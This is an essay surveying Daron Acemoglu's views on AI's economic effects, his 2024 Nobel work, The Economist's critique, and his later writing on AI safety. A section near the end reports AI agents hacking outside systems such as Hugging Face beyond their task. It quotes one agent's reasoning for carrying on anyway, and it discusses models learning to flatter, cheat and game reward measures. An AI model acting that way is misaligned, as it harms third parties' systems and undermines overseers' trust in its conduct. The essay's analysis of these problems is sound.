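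To change what firms develop, Acemoglu and Johnson proposed in the book subsidies for technology that helps workers, an end to tax rules that favour equipment over labour, and support for training. To weaken the companies that now decide which technologies are developed, they proposed breaking up the largest ones, taxing digital advertising, giving people rights over their data and repealing the American law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. They also wanted stronger unions and civic groups. They rejected a universal basic income as defeatist because it accepts that most people will have little to contribute.

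The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *Book review* that the book's authors had failed to convince him that innovation needs to be steered away from automation.

### How much growth to expect from AI

Acemoglu then used the task model to forecast how much AI would add to productivity. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first released in 2024) uses a version of Hulten's theorem to calculate the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Under this theorem, the rise equals the share of the economy made up of the tasks that become cheaper, multiplied by the average saving on them.

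Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect tasks worth 20 percent of GDP and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of the economy. Experiments suggested that AI saved about 27 percent of labour costs. Labour made up 53.5 percent of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving on each was about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

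Acemoglu thought even this estimate might be too high. The experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn, such as routine writing, where it is clear what counts as success. Harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, depend more on context and may have no objective measure of success from which a machine can learn. Allowing for these harder tasks reduced his estimate to less than 0.53 percent. His forecast for GDP was higher, at up to about 1.5 percent, because firms would also invest in new equipment. He expected AI to raise wage inequality less than earlier automation had, because it affects a wider range of workers. But he also expected it to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work.

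Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes the difference.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
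| Average saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The gap comes from several inputs. Aghion and Bunel's assumptions are 3, 2.2 and 1.5 times as high as Acemoglu's on the first three lines, and these differences multiply. Anton Korinek and co-authors used a similar method in a 2026 study published by the AI company Anthropic, and got results ranging from 0.7 to 13.4 percent over six years. The formula's accounting is sound, but the forecast's accuracy depends on guesses about which tasks AI will do and how soon.

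Cowen complained in a 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, that Acemoglu's estimate also excluded gains from better science because they might take more than ten years to arrive. If large gains come in years 10 to 15, Cowen wrote, the paper is misleading even if its words are literally defensible. This is a fair objection to anyone who cites 0.66 percent as a measure of AI's total value, though Acemoglu never claimed in the paper that it was one.

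### Agents and the revised estimate

The inputs dated quickly because Acemoglu took them from studies of early chatbots and image-recognition software, before companies had AI agents that could do long tasks with little supervision. In August 2026 *The Economist* attacked the forecast in an article on his career. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*, former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers criticised the analysis, and Acemoglu conceded that he had missed "agentic AI".

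This concession is significant because agents can change several inputs at once. If AI could affect tasks that make up 40 percent of the economy instead of 20, and firms found it profitable to automate 46 percent of those tasks instead of 23, the same formula would give a TFP gain of about 2.7 percent, four times the original estimate.

Acemoglu does not expect a change that large. He told Cowen in July 2026 that he would raise his numbers "a little bit, but not radically". Models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications ordinary firms need had developed slowly. But he said agents might help build those applications within two or three years, which would be a "game-changer" for small and medium-sized firms. Cowen suggested AI should add at least half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as information technology did in the late 1990s. Acemoglu said that would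 be amazing, but that the 1990s boom had followed 20 years of investment. He expected one or two very good years in the decade to 2034, but unspectacular growth on average.

He made the case at greater length in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, an essay in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI* (July 2026), which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). There he explained his 2024 estimate that AI would replace no more than 5 percent of human work within ten years. He had expected AI to be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks, about 20 percent of the work in the American economy, by the end of the 2020s. Based on how electricity and computers had spread, he thought firms would automate about a quarter of that work within the decade.

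His main example of slow progress came from his own experience. In 1997 he developed repetitive strain injuries in both arms and began to dictate with Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program that was already about 95 percent accurate. He expected it to improve rapidly, but the company that made it was sold in 2000 to a buyer that went bankrupt within months, and a later owner turned from consumers to hospitals and businesses. Acemoglu has used the software ever since, and thinks that speech recognition on personal computers is only slightly better than it was in 2000. His example shows how business failures can waste a good technology, but it concerns one product in a small market, whereas many well-funded companies now compete to sell AI.

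### What the productivity figures can show

The same essay says that AI's progress has yet to appear in productivity statistics. That counts against predictions of an immediate boom, but it can't settle the dispute over his forecast. Productivity growth varies from year to year by far more than 0.07 percentage points, so nobody could detect a gain of that size directly. A gain of about 0.7 points a year, Aghion and Bunel's figure, would also be hard to distinguish from a normal upswing for several years. Only gains as large as the highest forecasts, such as the 2.1 points a year in Korinek and co-authors' most extreme scenario, would soon be easy to see.

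Studies of individual workers are more informative. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, with generally smaller gains in studies of ordinary use. Acemoglu's assumed saving of 27 percent looks reasonable beside these figures, which predate the AI agents of 2026. The dispute is therefore more about how many tasks AI will affect. His caution on that point has some support, since over 70 percent of the experiments tested simple tasks. The evidence on jobs is mixed. American firms that adopted AI cut junior hiring by 13 percent, while studies in Denmark found effects of less than 1 percent.

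Even economists much more optimistic about AI expect delays. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent a year is still far above anything Acemoglu forecasts.

### The case for pro-worker AI

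Acemoglu's policy argument doesn't depend on the forecast being right, and it becomes more urgent if AI spreads faster than he expects. In February 2026 he, Johnson and Autor defined pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Their paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes five kinds of technological change: those that make labour more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, level differences in expertise, and create new tasks. Only the last is unambiguously good for workers. Satellite navigation, for instance, levels expertise by helping new taxi drivers, but it makes experienced drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable.

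In the July essay, Acemoglu gave the example of software that predicts what a pupil will find difficult, so that the teacher can help. He argued that people learn from a few examples, from experiments and from each other, while AI finds patterns in vast amounts of data, so it makes more sense to combine the two than to make AI imitate people. He thinks the industry pursues automation anyway because of its existing business models, a lack of competition, its fixation on human-level AI and its leaders' low opinion of human skills. In a comment that the MIT Stone Center reproduced, he said that companies market AI agents as replacements for people and called this "a losing proposition".

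The proposed policies have changed somewhat since the book. Dhaka Courier lists a 2023 programme that included limits on workplace surveillance, more AI expertise in government and support for worker-friendly AI in schools and health care. The 2026 version adds antitrust enforcement and intellectual-property protection for workers' expertise. Conversable Economist (2026) explains that the American corporate tax code treats spending on machinery more generously than spending on workers' training, a difference Acemoglu and his co-authors still want to remove. The July essay also calls for publicly funded demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market in which experts can sell high-quality data to AI developers.

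None of these proposals would require a regulator to approve AI systems. Acemoglu told Cowen that he had never argued for such a regulator, and that change has to begin with the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy in a supporting role. His programme is therefore less intrusive than some critics suppose, but also less definite. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defended him against The Economist but still found his proposals too vague.

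Noah Smith doubts that anyone can steer AI. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, he recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists, but their hiring and pay boomed. Smith argues that if the inventors of a technology can't tell whether it will replace workers or help them, they can hardly design it to do one and not the other. Acemoglu also cites radiologists, as evidence that forecasts of mass job losses tend to be wrong, but the example weakens his case for steering. The objection applies least to his tax proposal, because removing a subsidy for machinery, unlike choosing which projects deserve public money, doesn't require anyone to predict which inventions will create new work.

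## The 2024 Nobel prize and his public role since

In 2024, the year he released his forecast of AI's effect on growth, Acemoglu won the Nobel prize in economics for much older work. On 14 October the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave him, Simon Johnson and James Robinson a third of the prize each "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity". According to *Nobel economics prize goes to 3 economists* (Niemann, Corder and Wiseman, 2024), the committee credited them with showing how much a country's institutions matter for its prosperity. The Nobel Prize website describes the winning work as the research on European colonies and the theory of why institutions last and how they change. That description does not mention AI, and Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's main collaborator on automation, was not among the winners.

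In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) gave his own account of who contributed what. He and Robinson first talked in 1992, when Robinson presented a paper on strikes at the LSE and Acemoglu asked "probably way too many" questions. Both had read an article by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, which argued that England's move to parliamentary rule after 1688 made the government's promises to repay its loans believable. A few years later, this shared interest led to their theory of why elites extend the vote.

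The two also suspected that colonial institutions explained present incomes, but did not know how to take the idea further until Johnson, who came to MIT's business school in the late 1990s, helped them. He and Acemoglu asked why Europeans had settled in some colonies and not in others, which led them to look at disease. Johnson then spent long hours in libraries and found the work of the historian Philip Curtin, a key source for the settler-mortality data that critics later disputed.

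### The prize lecture

Acemoglu connected his work on institutions with his work on technology in his prize lecture, *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* (2024). He gave it at Stockholm University on 8 December and published a longer version the following June.

He began with evidence that institutions affect technology. Using settler mortality as an instrumental variable again, he estimated that one extra point on the World Bank's rule-of-law index, which runs from roughly −2 to 2, raises a former colony's total factor productivity by about 88 percent. Higher-scoring countries also export more advanced products, such as electronics and aerospace equipment. These estimates are open to the same doubts about the mortality data as the original ones.

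The rest of Acemoglu's argument uses a diagram of an imagined society with two groups, the rich, who hold power, and the poor. A curve, which he called the utility-technology possibilities frontier, shows the combinations of well-being that the two groups can reach, given the society's institutions and the technologies it could choose. A society can move along the curve, which changes who gets what, or the whole curve can shift, which changes how much there is to share. Weaker unions, for example, move a society along the curve towards the rich. Forced labour does this too, but it also shifts the curve inwards, because people who expect to lose what they produce work and invest less.

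In some cases, powerful people don't choose the highest curve because they have no good way to tax the gains and keep most of them, so they prefer a large share of a small total. In nineteenth-century South Africa, many Black farmers were beginning to prosper. British and Dutch colonists did not want the competition and wanted cheap labour for their own farms and mines, so they took land from the Black population.

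In other cases the rulers could tax the gains but fear that growth will cost them power. Friedrich von Gentz, a Habsburg official, explained why the government did not want the masses to become prosperous: "How could we otherwise rule over them?" Acemoglu put this fear into a short formula. Let C be the elite's yearly income now, A its higher income if it allows a new technology and stays in power, and B its lower income if it then loses power. The elite loses power in the following year with probability p, and values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's. Refusing the technology is worth C/(1 − δ), while allowing it is worth

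A + δ[(1 − p)A + pB]/(1 − δ).

The elite refuses when δ is greater than (A − C)/[p(A − B)]. In the table, C is 100, A is 120 and B is 40.

| Chance of losing power (invented figures) | Value of next year's money, δ | Allowing the technology is worth, per year | Elite's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 105.6 | Allow |
| 30% | 0.9 | 98.4 | Refuse |
| 30% | 0.8 | 100.8 | Allow |

Here the more patient elite blocks progress because it cares more about the power it might lose, whereas economists usually expect patience to encourage investment. An elite that feels secure may also accept a change that a frightened one would refuse.

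Acemoglu then turned to what he and Robinson call critical junctures, periods of upheaval in which small differences between societies can grow into large ones. The institutions of Mexico and the United States already differed before industrialisation, he told his audience, but the difference mattered much more once there were railways and factories to build. Successful societies can also go wrong. In medieval Venice, a few rich families took over politics and closed off the opportunities that had made the city prosperous. Companies such as Standard Oil might have done the same in the United States around 1900, but Acemoglu thought that reforms including antitrust laws, a federal income tax and more room for collective bargaining helped prevent it.

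He applied the same diagram to the digital age. From about 1980, American employers gained power over workers as unions weakened and more managers came to believe that their duty was to shareholders. This moved the country along the curve towards the rich. Companies then concentrated on technologies that replaced less educated workers, which changed the shape of the curve. AI could continue this trend. If its developers make it useful to workers, however, it could push the curve outwards and spread the gains more evenly.

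In a worse case, firms automate even tasks that people do better, and the curve moves inwards. Acemoglu argued that ideology can cause this waste, though an imbalance of power usually doesn't. If the leaders of technology companies regard workers as fallible and dispensable, they may automate more than is efficient. He cited his research with Alex He and Daniel le Maire, which suggests that chief executives influenced by the idea of putting shareholders first pay lower wages.

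In the lecture, Acemoglu is more tentative about AI than about colonies. He includes a diagram but doesn't estimate which way the curve is moving, and he says only that AI "can even be interpreted as a critical juncture". He calls the framework embryonic and admits that the role of ideology still lacks a formal model and statistical evidence. This gap is significant because his worst case for AI depends largely on ideology. The framework is currently compatible with either outcome, so it can't be used as a forecast.

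### The new book and The Economist's attack

In June 2026 Acemoglu joined the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. His latest book is about liberal democracy, and he discussed it that summer in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In both AI and liberal democracy, he said, "there is a tendency to escalate everything". In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans says the book criticizes attempts to engineer people's lives from the top down.

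On 17 August *The Economist* published a long attack on his record. It argued that he makes sweeping claims about institutions from poor data, that China's growth contradicts them, and that his pessimism about AI rests on a weak forecast. According to *Hürriyet Daily News*, the magazine acknowledged his exceptional output but quoted an unnamed economist who accused him of building models to promote "previously tried and failed populist policies". It also cited the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who raised the case of China, and the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who doubted that Acemoglu's recent paper on low birth rates applies to the present.

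Acemoglu replied on X that the article "feels like a hit piece" and had a troubling background that he would explain at some point. He asked the magazine to let him respond and said he would otherwise do so on X. He also defended the mortality data, repeating his old complaint about how much of the sample David Albouy had left out. On 21 August the journal *Nature* published his case for pro-worker AI.

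His defenders focused on the magazine's motives. A Project Syndicate commentary, reprinted by Dhaka Courier, questioned why an article about his scholarship ended with his influence on AI policy. It noted that the chief executive of *The Economist*'s largest shareholder has sat on the board of Meta, a large AI developer, since 2025, but did not claim that AI companies had ordered the attack. The left-wing magazine Jacobin also defended him. ECPS's *The Economist versus Acemoglu* placed the dispute in a wider debate about capitalism, arguing that four decades of policies favouring capital had reorganised the state's power around particular interests.

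Interest in AI policy may well explain the article's timing, but that doesn't refute the criticism of the mortality data, which Albouy was making long before Acemoglu's views on AI drew attention. Flaws in a 2001 paper on colonies are also little evidence about whether companies now automate too much.

### Distorted intelligence

In September Acemoglu moved from the economics of AI to its safety. That summer OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had also hacked outside systems. The heads of the leading AI companies responded by calling for slower development. They feared that AI might become very powerful and misaligned, meaning it acts against the goals people set for it.

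In an essay that Social Europe published as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), Acemoglu instead attributed the problem to how companies train their models, rather than how advanced the models are. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The score might measure users' approval, the number of tasks completed or the result of a test. Each is an imperfect measure of what people want, so a model can learn to flatter, to give wrong answers confidently or to cheat. One OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that hacking an outside system was beyond what it was meant to do, but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

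In the essay, Acemoglu also suggests how the damage might spread. Companies keep adjusting the same large model for one task after another, when they could build separate applications for, say, legal work and programming. He suspects that each adjustment teaches the model to do well on a particular measure and may distort its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. He calls the result distorted intelligence. In the Norwegian version, *Vi har bygget en motor* (Agenda Magasin, 2026), he compares AI to a car with an impressive engine but steering and brakes that may not work. He rejects the picture of a supercar that wants to take the wheel because it drives better than its owner.

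He therefore wants simpler measures that are harder to game, and models that stay within clearly defined areas of work. He argues that people should not rely on frontier models until they are fit for use.

Acemoglu's account of cheating is well supported, and Anthropic itself blamed its incidents partly on models' reckless pursuit of narrow tasks. The idea that repeated training makes the whole model more brittle is much more speculative. He concedes that nobody can be certain, because the models are so complex and opaque. Frontier models also kept improving at mathematics, science and programming throughout 2026, which is some evidence against the idea.

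In early October Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on X, and Gans answered them one by one. Gans agreed that people in AI companies impose their own preferences on everyone else, since somebody always chooses what a model should aim for. But he rejected the choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence, because a system can be both. AI safety researchers have worried about that combination for years. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI pursues its goal of making paperclips so capably that it destroys everything people value.

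Recent evidence supports Gans on this point. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that models game their targets in more sophisticated ways as they become more capable. Early systems exploited simple loopholes, as when one steered a boat in circles in a game, while recent ones have mounted coordinated cyberattacks. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, so Acemoglu could still be right to hope that better training would help. But even a rare failure by a very capable system can do great harm.

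Part of the disagreement is over what "intelligence" means. Acemoglu defines it as something general and well adapted to its surroundings, and points out that even plants and insects pursue goals. By that definition, a model that hacks a company to pass a test isn't acting very intelligently. It can still be dangerous, and Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control only on the condition that companies train and monitor them better.

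Gans also objected to the proposed remedy of confining AI to safe areas. He argued that this would treat AI like a dangerous pathogen and leave experiments to a few organisations. Under such a rule, he said, most current uses of AI would never have appeared, and start-ups would have had little chance. Gans declared an interest, because he has his own AI teaching company. He would rather deal with problems as they arise, as societies do with people, who also have distorted aims.

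This objection is stronger because Acemoglu made a similar point in his Nobel lecture, arguing that top-down institutions hold back innovation by discouraging experiments. Still, learning from mistakes works best when the mistakes are small and the people who make them suffer the consequences. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A rule restricting what agents may do on other people's systems would address much of Acemoglu's concern and still allow most of the experiments that Gans values.

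### Democratic control

Acemoglu's second question to his readers on X was who should decide the direction of AI. He found it inconsistent to say both that AI will transform work, politics and daily life and that experts should direct it. He wrote that if AI is even half as important as its makers claim, then in a democracy, democratic institutions should decide its direction.

He listed four arguments on the other side: that polarised democracies decide badly, that most citizens don't understand AI well enough, that competition between companies and countries will keep development on a good path, and that today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust. He found much of this unconvincing. He replied that societies can overcome polarisation and that big decisions sometimes bring people together.

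The argument about knowledge is harder to dismiss, but it applies more to means than to ends. Most voters cannot judge how to train a model, but they can judge whether they want AI in their children's schools or software that tracks them at work. Competition is a weaker safeguard than it looks, since rival companies can all pursue the same narrow measures. In July, Conversations with Tyler raised the separate question of whether open-source models undercut his worry about centralisation. Such models give users more freedom to adapt AI, but the companies that train them still make the most expensive choices.

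What Acemoglu means by democratic control remains rather unclear. In July he said that he had never argued for a regulator to approve AI systems, but it is hard to see how a country could keep unsafe models out of use without someone to inspect them. One possible answer comes from the American reforms he praised in his Nobel lecture, which included the creation of the Federal Reserve, a central bank that relies heavily on experts. Elected politicians set its purpose and gave it its powers, and they could do the same for a body that oversees AI.
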